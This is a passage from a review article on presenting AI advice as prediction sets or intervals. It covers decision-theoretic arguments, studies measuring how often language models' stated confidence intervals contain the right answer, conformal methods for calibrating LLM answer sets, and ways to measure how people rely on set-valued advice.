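The main argument for sets is that the case for probabilities assumes they are accurate. Wang, Zhou and Dobriban (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization*, give an example in which a small error changes the decision. A storm would do damage of 1 and a protective barrier costs 0.10, so putting up the barrier is worthwhile if the probability of a storm is above 10%. The forecast is 15%, but the true probability is 5%. Someone who trusts the forecast puts up the barrier and has an expected loss of 0.95, measured in units of the barrier's cost and relative to the best choice in hindsight. Leaving the barrier down would have given an expected loss of 0.45.

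They adapted Wang and Dobriban's rule to decisions made one after another, with feedback from earlier outcomes. On four time-series problems, the adapted rule had a lower average loss than the alternatives, which included acting directly on the model's probabilities and two methods that correct for errors in them. This is the best evidence that basing decisions on a set can improve them as well as make them safer. However, the method chose the actions automatically and learned from outcomes as they arrived, whereas a clinic that discharges a patient may not find out for years whether the mole was benign.

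Sets also have thresholds, so a small error in the model's probability can move melanoma in or out of the set. Under the max-min rule, this switches the decision just as abruptly.

Better probabilities are another remedy. Full calibration over many labels is impractical, but *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that less is often enough. It considers a person who guards against the worst distribution consistent with whatever calibration the forecasts have. This person trusts the forecast if it is fully calibrated, but ignores it and plays safe if it has no calibration at all. Trusting the forecast is already optimal at a much weaker level called decision calibration, where the forecasts need only be right on average among the cases that lead to each action. For the melanoma decision, the average forecast has to match the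 actual rate of melanoma among patients whom the doctor would discharge, and also among those whom the doctor would biopsy. This is much easier to achieve than full calibration, and it removes much of the reason to give up on probabilities. The designer has to know the decision, but that is also true for the optimal sets of Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues.

Advice can also be given as a range of probabilities, which preserves more information than a set of labels. Simeone describes how to compute one from past cases that look the same as the new one. If 1% of 1,000 such patients had melanoma, his formula gives a margin of about 4.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. The true risk could be as high as 5.7%, so a cautious doctor orders a biopsy. With 10,000 such patients, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points and the upper end falls to 2.5%. The same doctor can then discharge the patient, even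 though the set {benign, melanoma} would be the same in both cases.

This loss of information is the main argument against sets, and it leads to excess caution. If 500 patients, each with a 1% chance of melanoma, all receive {benign, melanoma}, the max-min rule leads to 500 biopsies at a total cost of 1,500, while discharging them would have an expected cost of 500. Raising the coverage target puts melanoma in more sets, which leads to more biopsies. Whoever chooses the target therefore also decides how cautious the doctor will be, possibly without knowing what a biopsy or a missed melanoma costs.

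Hullman and colleagues nevertheless think sets may have benefits that this kind of analysis misses. A list of concrete possibilities might be easier to grasp than a probability, and it might remind a doctor of a diagnosis they would otherwise not have considered. Such a reminder has no value in the theory because the ideal decision-maker has already considered every state.

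## Tests of language models: do their sets and intervals contain the right answer?

The guarantees of the decision rules in the previous section hold only if the stated coverage is right. Researchers can check this without human users by giving a language model questions with known answers, collecting its ranges or lists, and counting how many contain the right answer.

Whether a language model's set or interval contains the right answer depends heavily on how it was produced. A chatbot asked for a 90% interval will write two numbers, but nothing ensures that such intervals contain the right answer 90% of the time. Software can instead ask the model the same question many times and build a set from the replies, using a cutoff tuned on questions with known answers. In every test below, the intervals that models wrote themselves contained the right answer less often than stated. Sets built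 from repeated replies do much better, provided that at least one reply is right.

### Intervals that the model writes itself

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 Fermi problems, which ask only for the right order of magnitude. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The model could reason briefly before it had to give two whole-number exponents, so 12 and 14 meant "between 10¹² and 10¹⁴". The prompt also set a confidence level, from 90% to 99.8%. The main test used three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time.

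Asking GPT-4o-mini for a higher confidence level barely changed how often its intervals contained the right answer. Its 90% intervals contained the right answer 63% of the time, its 95% intervals 59% and its 99% intervals 64%.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a full distribution over possible answers but uses only a random slice of it in any one reply. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, an interval spanning 99% of the slice spans about 64% of the full distribution, and one spanning 90% of the slice spans about 59%. This roughly fits the flat results, but the idea is an assumption, and other mechanisms could also produce them. If the assumption holds, one could get a 90% interval by asking the same question many times, then taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. The paper proves that this would recover the ends of the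 model's full distribution under the assumption, but doesn't test the method on real models.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who score extremely high in conscientiousness. Many of the answers came from raw survey data, so a model was unlikely to have read the exact figure. The models' stated 95% intervals contained between 9% and 44% of the true values. Larger models did better (42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, against 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5). The intervals missed so often partly because the estimates themselves were far off. On percentages from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

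In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for a complete probability distribution instead of an interval, because two endpoints may be a clumsy way to express doubt. Their 178 questions covered wages, company finance and health. They compared each model's distribution with one computed from five random observations of the same population, using a score that rewards both accuracy and realistic uncertainty. o4-mini, one of the better models, matched the five observations on company finance and did worse on wages and health. Across the models, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

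### Forecasts and data analysis

Recall is a hard test because the model has nothing to consult. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) instead let models search about 320,000 news articles before forecasting quantities such as the 2025 deficit in the world's silver supply. All 1,000 questions resolved after the models' training data ended. The models' intervals were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and the researchers told models to use "wide intervals" if a search found nothing relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the eleven models at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%.

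The models did worst on large quantities. Most models' intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Every model tended to give wider intervals, relative to the true value, when its estimates were further off. A user could therefore treat an unusually wide interval as a warning while ignoring its stated 90% confidence level.

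In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to predict how a planned change to a machine-learning experiment would alter the result. In tests on 24 prediction tasks, the model's 80% intervals, which should contain about 80% of outcomes, contained 51.4%.

More recent models' intervals still contain the right answer too rarely, even when the models can calculate them from data. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, a short story about cause and effect, a data file and the tools to analyse it. One story was about how far irrigation increases soil erosion. The data were synthetic, so the true effect was known exactly. Of 2,231 intervals with a stated coverage of 95%, 39% contained the true effect. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on the yes-or-no and category questions in both of the paper's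 exams, but only 46% of its intervals contained the true effect.

Coverage was 79% when the models had clean data on every relevant variable and 29% when they had to reconstruct important ones from very noisy measurements. Most of the failed analyses that Leban and colleagues examined had used a standard formula or a bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to see how much the estimate changes. These methods measure chance variation in the sample but can miss the error from treating a noisy reconstruction as the real variable, which is probably why the intervals were so narrow.

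Leban and colleagues classify 72% of the intervals that missed as correctly centred but too narrow, and calculate that the typical one needed to be 2.7 times as wide. "Correctly centred" overstates the accuracy of some of these. In one task the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated about −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. They count that estimate as acceptable because their measure of error is loose when effects are small. A policymaker who read the interval would conclude that there might be no effect.

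| Test | What the models estimated | Stated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | orders of magnitude | 99% | 65% on average |
| Hobor and colleagues | population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | future quantities in the news | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Ning and colleagues | results of planned experiments | 80% | 51.4% |
| Leban and colleagues | causal effects in a data file | 95% | 39% overall, 46% for GPT-6 Astra |

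The questions in these rows differ too much to show a trend over time. In the news test, newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally covered the right answer more often than their predecessors. But better models are also given harder questions, and the 2026 results give little reason to expect the gap to close without a deliberate correction.

### What narrows the gap

Asking for a specific confidence level improves coverage. When Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90% from the prompt, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Assistants also volunteer ranges. When asked for the population of Montreal in 2027, GPT-5.1 estimated 4.76 million and added a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, without stating a confidence level. Users probably see many such ranges, which are likely to be narrower than a 90% interval should be.

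More reasoning has mixed effects. In the news test, going from low to high effort raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Hobor and colleagues found no significant effect on coverage across models, although the intervals got wider. Extra information doesn't reliably help either. News search helped the weaker forecasters most, but in a small trial on population statistics, web search raised the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. Extra width only helps if it goes to the cases where the estimate is wrong. When Ning and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a written explanation of why the planned change should work, its intervals became 21% wider but their coverage fell slightly, to 49.3%.

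A model's internal probabilities may reflect its uncertainty better than its written intervals do. For GPT-4o-mini, Epstein and colleagues read the probability of each possible exponent and built a set by adding the most likely ones until their combined probability reached the target. Coverage rose from 63% to 85% at the 90% target and from 64% to 90% at the 99% target. The method needs no past questions with known answers, but it doesn't guarantee the target coverage, and it requires access to the probabilities, which the other two companies' interfaces did not provide in enough detail.

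The most dependable correction is to widen the intervals using past questions, as in split conformal prediction. Epstein and colleagues moved both ends of every interval outward by the same margin, as conformalized quantile regression does. A margin of two powers of ten, for example, turns an interval from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ into one from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁶. The correction brought all three models close to their targets.

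Wider intervals could be less useful, so the paper also reports the Winkler score, which adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the answer. The penalty grows with the size of the miss and with the confidence level, and lower scores are better. At 99% confidence, the correction cut GPT-4o-mini's score from 238 to 109, so the penalties fell by more than the width grew.

Hobor and colleagues made the margin proportional to each interval's stated width, because their answers ranged from percentages to salaries. The new interval extends q widths on either side of the estimate, and the calibration questions determine q. Coverage came close to 95% in most cases, with q typically between 2 and 5. By their formula, this makes the intervals four to ten times as wide, not two to five times as they report. With q = 3, for example, a range of 25% to 35% around an estimate of 30% becomes 0%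 to 60%. They recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each model and topic, but a 95% target needs at least 19.

### From numbers to lists of answers

For a question with a few possible answers, one could ask the model how confident it is in each and list the most likely ones until their total reaches 90%. This would probably fail because models' confidence figures can add up to far more than 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collected models' confidence in each of four options, only one of which could be right. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, the average total across models ranged from 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer, and from 198% to 315% when the assistant supplied it.

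Suppose a model rates four options as 90%, 60%, 30% and 20% likely. A list that adds options until their total reaches 90% contains only the first. Dividing each figure by the total of 200% gives 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, and the list then needs three options to reach 90%. The rescaled figures would still need calibrating.

Open-ended questions have a further difficulty, which is that there are no options to rank. A doctor who describes a rash and asks for a diagnosis might get any of hundreds of conditions, in any wording. Methods based on sampling get the model to generate the options:

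1. Ask the same question several times, with enough randomness in the replies for them to differ.
2. Merge replies that mean the same thing.
3. Rank the merged answers by frequency or by another measure of reliability.
4. Do the same for past questions with known answers, and find the cutoff that keeps an acceptable answer often enough.
5. For a new question, return every merged answer that passes the cutoff.

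Suppose that, of ten replies about the rash, four are "psoriasis", three are "atopic eczema", two are "atopic dermatitis" and one is "ringworm". Atopic eczema and atopic dermatitis are the same condition, so merging them gives five replies, which puts that condition ahead of psoriasis. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, notes that merging can correct a wrong leading answer in this way.

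Mouzouni ranks answers by how often the model gives them and calibrates the cutoff rank on past questions. Suppose the highest-ranked acceptable answer was first on six of nine past questions, second on two and third on one. For an 80% target, the method uses the eighth smallest of these ranks, which is 2, so it returns the top two answers, here atopic eczema and psoriasis. It uses only the model's replies, so it works with commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. But the result is close to a top-k list with a calibrated k. In this example, the list always has two answers unless the model gives fewer than two distinct ones.

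*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that lets the number of replies in the set vary more. The score combines the model's internal uncertainty about a reply, the reply's average similarity to the other replies, and the size of its group relative to the largest group. Two replies belong to the same group if a separate language model judges that each implies the other. The set contains every reply whose score passes the cutoff, so it can include several replies with similar scores, but may include only one if that reply scores clearly better than the rest.

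Li and colleagues set the cutoff according to the error rate the user will accept. If that rate is 20% and there are 99 past questions, they take the strictest cutoff that leaves at most 19 of them without an acceptable answer. The result for the new question is unknown, so they count it as a failure too, which gives at most 20 failures out of 100.

For both methods, a person or a program must decide which past answers were acceptable. Using another language model would be cheap but risky. Mouzouni found that a model that judged each answer only once approved between 38% and 94% of the wrong answers. Such labels would make the system look better than it is, and the resulting cutoff would be too strict to reach the promised coverage.

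### When no sample is right

A cutoff can only filter the replies the model has given. If the rash is a drug reaction and none of the ten replies mentions one, even the full list misses the diagnosis. Earlier methods often assumed that at least one sampled reply would be acceptable, which Li and colleagues consider unrealistic for open-ended questions.

Li and colleagues estimate the resulting limit from past questions. Suppose that for 15 of 99 questions, none of the samples is acceptable. Their minimum risk level is then 15/100, or 15%, so 90% coverage cannot be promised with this model and this number of samples. The paper's theorem allows any target error rate of 15% or more, but the cutoff rule also counts the new question as a possible failure, so it needs at least 16%. The difference is negligible with a large calibration set. They report that, for targets above the limit, coverage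 held on the test questions across six language tasks and five models.

A user who needs 90% coverage can draw more samples, which helps if the model sometimes produces the right answer. It won't help much if the model has never learned about the drug reaction. The alternatives are a better model or a lower target.

Mouzouni keeps the same target with a different guarantee. With the stated probability, the set either contains an acceptable answer or carries a flag warning that the right answer may not be among the samples. The method adds a place for "something else" after all the sampled answers in the ranking, and it flags the set when the calibrated rank reaches that place. The guarantee holds for any model, but a system could satisfy it by flagging every set, so one also needs to know how often the flag appears.

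With a 90% target, Mouzouni's sets contained an acceptable answer for at least 94.9% of solvable questions in all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark. "Solvable" means that at least one sampled answer was acceptable, which nobody can know for a new question. The cutoff therefore rarely discarded an acceptable answer, but the figure overstates how often a user would receive one.

The paper also reports how often the most frequent answer alone is acceptable. Estimates ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. The case for a set is much stronger at 66.5% than at 96.8%, where a single answer already exceeds a 90% target and a longer list would mostly add wrong answers.

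### Correct coverage and useful sets

Reaching the coverage target can require long lists. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested four small open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, with a target of only 70%. When calibration used the same settings as the test, coverage was within 1.5 percentage points of the target, but the sets contained 3.5 to 5.3 options on average. Someone who receives five options still has to do most of the work of choosing an answer, and about 30% of the time the set doesn't contain the right one.

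The same paper shows how easily calibration breaks. The deployed models ran in a compressed form with a particular setting for randomness. When the calibration data came from other settings, coverage fell short of the target by 15 to 22 points on average, and by up to 31 points in the worst case. The sets also shrank to between 2.2 and 3.1 options on average, which a user might well have taken as a sign of a more certain model. One of the paper's corrections restored coverage to within 1.5 points of the target, but it also made the sets as large as before. A company that compresses its model to save money should therefore calibrate again, even if the answers look much the same.

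A test of coverage also does not measure how a person will read the output. Suppose the calibrated rank in Mouzouni's method is 2 and all ten replies about a rash are "psoriasis". There is no second answer, so "something else" takes second place and the flag appears. This happens on every question where all the replies agree, and those are often the easiest questions. The doctor sees a single diagnosis with a warning that the answer may be something else. If five replies were eczema and four were psoriasis, the doctor would see both diagnoses with no warning. The first output counts as a success in the test whether or not the patient has psoriasis, but the doctor may reasonably conclude that the first case is more doubtful than the second.

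## How reliance on a set or an interval is measured

Researchers who study how well people use AI advice usually measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it helps and keeping one's own judgment when it does not. They designed most of their measures for single answers, and several do not work when the advice is a set.

### The judge-advisor design

Most experiments on reliance borrow the judge-advisor system, a design from research on advice between people. The judge is the person who decides, and the advisor here is an AI system.

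1. The judge studies the case and gives a first answer without help.
2. The advice appears.
3. The judge gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first.

A person's first answer, given before seeing the advice, matters because final agreement doesn't show whether the advice changed their mind. If a doctor and a system both conclude "psoriasis", the doctor may have thought so all along. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, analysed four studies of medical diagnosis with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of decisions, but how much the AI improved decisions varied considerably between types of examination.

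*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, as in the judge-advisor design. Outside the laboratory, a system often shows its advice together with the case, so the user never commits to an answer beforehand. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) compared the two ways of presenting advice and concluded that neither suits every use. Results from the judge-advisor design may therefore not carry over to a clinic where the list is on the screen from the start.

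### Measures for a single answer

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two widely used rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept the correct answer. If a doctor starts out wrong and gets correct advice in 20 cases, and switches to the correct answer in 12 of them, relative AI reliance is 60%.

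Both rates exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice. If a doctor diagnoses psoriasis, sees that the system also suggests psoriasis, and keeps the diagnosis, an observer cannot tell whether the doctor relied on the system.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. People who saw only the AI's answer switched to it in 29.6% of disagreements where it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer in 71.9% of disagreements where it was wrong (relative self-reliance). Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these people still switched to the AI's answer in 28.1% of disagreements where it was wrong, almost as often as when it was right.

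A second group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI. They switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which uses the same design for advice from language models, divides the rate of switching to correct advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people switch to correct and wrong advice equally often. The ratio for the hotel reviews is 1.05 without the highlights and 1.27 with them.

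A single combined score can hide whether people can tell correct advice from wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the share of trials in which people either followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice. This share rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as the researchers added more detail to the advice, but people got no better at telling correct advice from wrong. They followed the advice more often, which raised their score because the AI was right in 75% of trials. Someone who followed every piece of advice without looking at the case would have scored 75%.

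For numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first values an item at 100, reads an estimate of 140 and settles on 125, the weight of advice is 25/40, or 0.625. A weight of 0 means the person did not move, and 1 means they adopted the advice. Campagner and colleagues point out that the weight does not show whether the move was an improvement. In this example, it is 0.625 whether the true value is 130 or 90. They also give the formula with absolute values, under which a person who moves away from the advice, from 100 to 75, also scores 0.625. The weight is uninformative for labels such as eczema and psoriasis, because a person cannot move part of the way from one to the other.

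### A set of labels

Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied these measures when a person can accept or reject the advice. But a doctor who accepts the set "psoriasis or eczema" still has to choose between the two diagnoses.

Suppose a rash could be psoriasis, eczema, ringworm or a drug reaction, and the system returns {psoriasis, eczema}. The person's first answer and the truth can combine in six ways, and each combination allows three kinds of final answer. The verdicts below use Schemmer and colleagues' definitions where they apply.

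| Truth | First answer | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong, in the set | Final answer wrong, outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| psoriasis | psoriasis | good: kept a correct answer | poor: gave it up for eczema | poor: gave up the answer and the set |
| psoriasis | eczema | good result, but the set gave no reason to switch | unclear: the set allowed the first answer | poor: left a set that contained the truth |
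| psoriasis | ringworm | good: used the set to find the truth | mixed: followed the set but chose wrongly | poor: ignored a set that contained the truth |
| ringworm | ringworm | good: resisted a wrong set | poor: followed a wrong set | unclear: resisted the set but lost the correct answer |
| ringworm | psoriasis | good result, against both the first answer and the set | unclear: the set supported an existing error | unclear: left a wrong set for another error |
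| ringworm | drug reaction | good result, without help from the set | unclear: one error replaced another | unclear: resisted a wrong set but was still wrong |

The second row is impossible with a single answer. If the advice is "psoriasis" and that is correct, it contradicts a doctor who first said "eczema" and gives them a reason to reconsider. The set {psoriasis, eczema} is also correct, but it includes the doctor's mistake. If the doctor stays with eczema, it would be unfair to count this as rejecting correct advice, since eczema was in the set, but counting it as following correct advice would hide the wrong diagnosis.

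The first row also changes. A single answer that matches the doctor's can only confirm it. A set that includes the doctor's correct answer also includes an alternative, and the doctor may switch to it. Schemmer and colleagues' rates leave out cases of agreement, so a researcher who counts this row as agreement would miss any harm from showing the alternative.

In the third row, the result depends on what "following" means. Suppose 100 doctors first say "ringworm" and the truth is psoriasis. After reading the set, 60 switch to psoriasis, 25 switch to eczema and 15 stay with ringworm. If any answer inside the set counts as following the advice, 85% followed correct advice. If only the right diagnosis counts, the figure is 60%. The first figure measures how persuasive the set was, and the second also depends on how well doctors chose between its labels. A study needs to report both figures to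 separate these effects.

The last two rows are a problem even when the advice is a single answer. According to Raees and Papangelis, researchers use three competing definitions, which give different results when a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and still ends up right. Under the traditional definition, this is appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because they consider it collaboration rather than reliance. Under the third definition, which is based on how far technology dominates its users, it is beneficial under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten used the first definition, ten the second and two the third.

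Sets and single answers are also hard to compare because the same patient can be classified differently under each. Suppose a model's top label is correct for 70 of 100 patients, and its sets contain the correct condition for 90. For 20 patients, the single answer is wrong but the set is right. These patients count towards relative self-reliance in a group that sees single answers if the doctor's first answer was correct, but they count as cases of correct advice in a group that sees sets.

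These 20 patients are probably harder to diagnose than the 70, so the doctors given sets could use correct advice at a lower rate even if both groups behaved equally well. Directly comparing the two groups' reliance rates is misleading because each rate is calculated over different patients. Researchers can instead compare how accurate the final answers are, or how much harm the mistakes do, over all 100 patients.

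### An interval

The weight of advice is calculated from a single number for the advice, so an experimenter must choose one to represent an interval. Suppose the advice is "120 to 160" and someone changes their estimate from 100 to 125. The weight is 0.625 if the experimenter uses the midpoint, 140. It is 1.25 with the near edge, 120, which would normally mean that the person overshot the advice, and 0.42 with the far edge, 160. The same change therefore looks like partial, excessive or weak reliance, depending on which number the experimenter uses.

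| First estimate | Final estimate | Weight against midpoint | Weight against near edge | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 0.625 | 1.25 | 30 | 5 |
| 100 | 140 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 30 | 10 |
| 130 | 130 | 0 | starts inside | 0 | 0 |
| 130 | 140 | 1.00 | starts inside | 0 | 10 |
| 150 | 135 | 1.50 | starts inside | 20 | 5 |
| 140 | 130 | undefined | starts inside | 10 | 0 |

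A person who starts at 130 and stays there gets a weight of 0, the same as someone who never read the advice, even though staying was reasonable because the interval contained 130. A person who moves from 130 to the midpoint, 140, gets a weight of 1 but turns a perfect estimate into an error of 10. If the first estimate is exactly 140, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by the gap to the midpoint, which is zero.

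Using the midpoint also discards the width, which is the reason for giving an interval. The intervals 120 to 160 and 139 to 141 have the same midpoint, so a person who moves from an initial estimate of 100 to a final estimate of 125 scores 0.625 with either one. In the first case, the final estimate lies within the advised interval. In the second, it falls 14 below the interval, and the person has rejected a very precise estimate.

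An interval can affect someone who doesn't change their estimate. A person who starts at 130 may feel more confident after reading "120 to 160", and a narrower interval around 130 would probably reassure them more. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the advice. Ratings like these could distinguish people who were reassured by an interval from those who ignored it, which no measure of change in the estimate can do.

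### Separate measures for using advice and benefiting from it

Mishra and Schoeffer developed what they describe as the first formal framework for measuring appropriate reliance on set-valued advice. It keeps the judge-advisor sequence and covers both labels and numbers. For labels, they first set out the dimensions that an evaluation must include, then define two rates, the correct reliance rate on AI and the correct reliance rate on self, which together describe how appropriate a person's reliance is.

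The third and fourth rows of the rash table illustrate the distinction. A doctor who moves from ringworm to psoriasis because of the set has relied correctly on the AI. A doctor who stays with ringworm when the set wrongly excludes it has relied correctly on their own judgment. Separate rates for the two are useful here for the same reason as with single answers: a doctor who always chooses from within the set might do very well on the first rate but would fail on the second. The doctor who stays with eczema inside a correct set is harder to classify, and any rule has to settle whether staying inside the set counts as using it.

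For numerical estimates, Mishra and Schoeffer separate the quantity of AI reliance from its quality. Quantity measures whether the person used the advice, and quality measures whether relying on it brought them closer to the truth than their first estimate. In the interval example, the person who moves from 100 to 125 used the advice and reduced their error from 30 to 5. The one who moves from 130 to 140 also used it, but ended up further from the truth. The weight of advice is lower for the first person than for the second, and it does not show that only the first benefited.

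The separation matters more for numbers than for labels, because an interval can help even when it misses the true value. If the true value is 170, the interval 120 to 160 is wrong, but someone who moves their estimate from 100 to 125 still reduces their error from 70 to 45. An interval that contains the true value can also do harm. If the true value is 130, someone who moves from 125 to the interval's midpoint of 140 doubles their error from 5 to 10. A measure that starts by sorting intervals into correct and incorrect would give the wrong result for both people.

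Mishra and Schoeffer report that their framework reveals differences in how people work with AI that existing measures do not detect. The framework measures reliance, so it does not by itself show whether sets or intervals are better than single answers.

### Bad luck and bad reliance

Mishra and Schoeffer's measure of quality and Schemmer and colleagues' rates both depend on the correct answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects that the assessment of a person's reliance then depends partly on chance. Hullman and colleagues object to scoring decisions by accuracy on similar grounds. *In Search of Verifiability* proposes strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should defer to the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would.

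*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance in cases where the person's own answer and the AI's answer differ, and treats the final decision as a choice between the two. The reliance level is the share of these cases in which the person chooses the AI's answer. The appropriate level is the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each answer is to be right, given everything visible in the case.

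Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about the rashes of 100 patients, and in each case one of them is right. For 60 patients, the photograph of the rash is sharp, and the model is right in 80% of cases. For the other 40, the photograph is blurred, and the doctor, who has seen the patient, is right in 70% of cases. The doctor follows the model in 80% of all cases, regardless of whether the photograph is sharp or blurred.

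| Decision-maker | Cases in which they follow the model | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the doctor's answer | 0 | 40 |
| Always follows the model | 100 | 60 |
| Ideal: follows the model on sharp photographs only | 60 | 76 |
| Ideal, but required to follow the model 80 times | 80 | 68 |
| The real doctor | 80 | 56 |

The ideal decision-maker accepts the model's answer in 12 cases where it is wrong and rejects it in 12 where it is right. A measure based on outcomes would count all 24 as reliance errors, even though the decision-maker could not have decided better.

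The real doctor gets 20 fewer diagnoses right than the ideal, a shortfall that Guo and colleagues split into two losses. Reliance loss is the 8 diagnoses lost by following the model too often, since even someone who chose the right cases would get only 68 right while following it that often. Discrimination loss is the other 12, lost by following the model in the wrong cases. They divide each loss by the most that combining the doctor and the model could add over the better one alone, here 76 − 60 = 16, which gives 0.5 and 0.75.

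The two losses need different remedies. Telling the doctor the model's overall accuracy might correct the reliance level, but it would not help the doctor notice that blurred photographs are the problem. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions. They found that participants followed the AI too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but that this caused very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions.

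In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering the human answers. Such an experiment is a poor test of whether people can combine their own answers with the AI's. The third reanalysis covered predictions of whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction, as in the judge-advisor design, had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it at once. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the behaviour that the researcher wants to measure.

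Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' definition covers accepting good advice but not rejecting bad advice. The objection is fair for the reliance level, because a doctor can follow the model in exactly 60 cases but choose the wrong 60. Discrimination loss measures that failure, so the objection is much weaker against the framework as a whole.

Measures of reliance can mistake bad luck for poor use of a set. Suppose a patient's calibrated probabilities are 48% for psoriasis, 43% for eczema and 9% for ringworm, and the doctor is given the set {psoriasis, eczema}. If every wrong diagnosis is equally bad and the doctor has no other information, the best answer is psoriasis, which will be wrong in 52% of such cases. The doctor will appear to have chosen badly from a correct set in 43% of cases and to have trusted a wrong set in another 9%. Sets tend to be longer for difficult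 cases, so people will appear to use long sets badly even when they use them as well as anyone could.

Luck matters less when researchers compare two forms of advice. If they randomly assign people to see sets or single answers for the same patients, luck affects both groups alike and averages out over enough cases. A difference in average accuracy or loss is then good evidence about the advice. However, the researchers still cannot look at individual wrong answers and label each one as over-reliance or under-reliance.

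Guo and colleagues' method does not apply directly to sets, because it assumes a choice between two answers. A doctor who first said "ringworm" and then reads {psoriasis, eczema} has at least three. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for numbers, where people often settle on a value that is neither their own nor the AI's. The natural extension is to let the ideal decision-maker choose any available action after seeing the case, the first answer and the set. This is the value-of-information calculation that Hullman and colleagues use, with the first answer added to the signal. It would allow sets, intervals, single answers and probabilities to be compared by expected loss. It would also cover a doctor who reads {benign, melanoma} and orders a biopsy, which is a sensible response but not a diagnosis, so it can't be scored by whether it is in the set.

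The extension needs a lot of data because a researcher would have to estimate how often each condition occurs for every combination of first answer and set. With 20 possible labels, there are 20 first answers and 190 sets of two, which make 3,800 combinations before counting sets of other sizes or any feature of the case. Guo and colleagues already face this problem with single answers. They calculate an upper limit for the ideal decision-maker by treating the experiment's results as the true frequencies, which makes the ideal look better than anyone could be. For a lower limit, they group similar cases and estimate one frequency for each group. With sets, the gap between these limits could be wide, and a researcher might then be unable to tell how much of a doctor's shortfall was avoidable.

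## Experiments comparing a set of labels with a single answer

Most experiments on sets of labels randomly assign volunteers to different kinds of advice and compare how often their final answers are right, which avoids the difficulties of measuring reliance. In the experiments below, people could choose any label, even one outside the set, but some other designs limit them to labels in the set.

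### How people respond to a single answer

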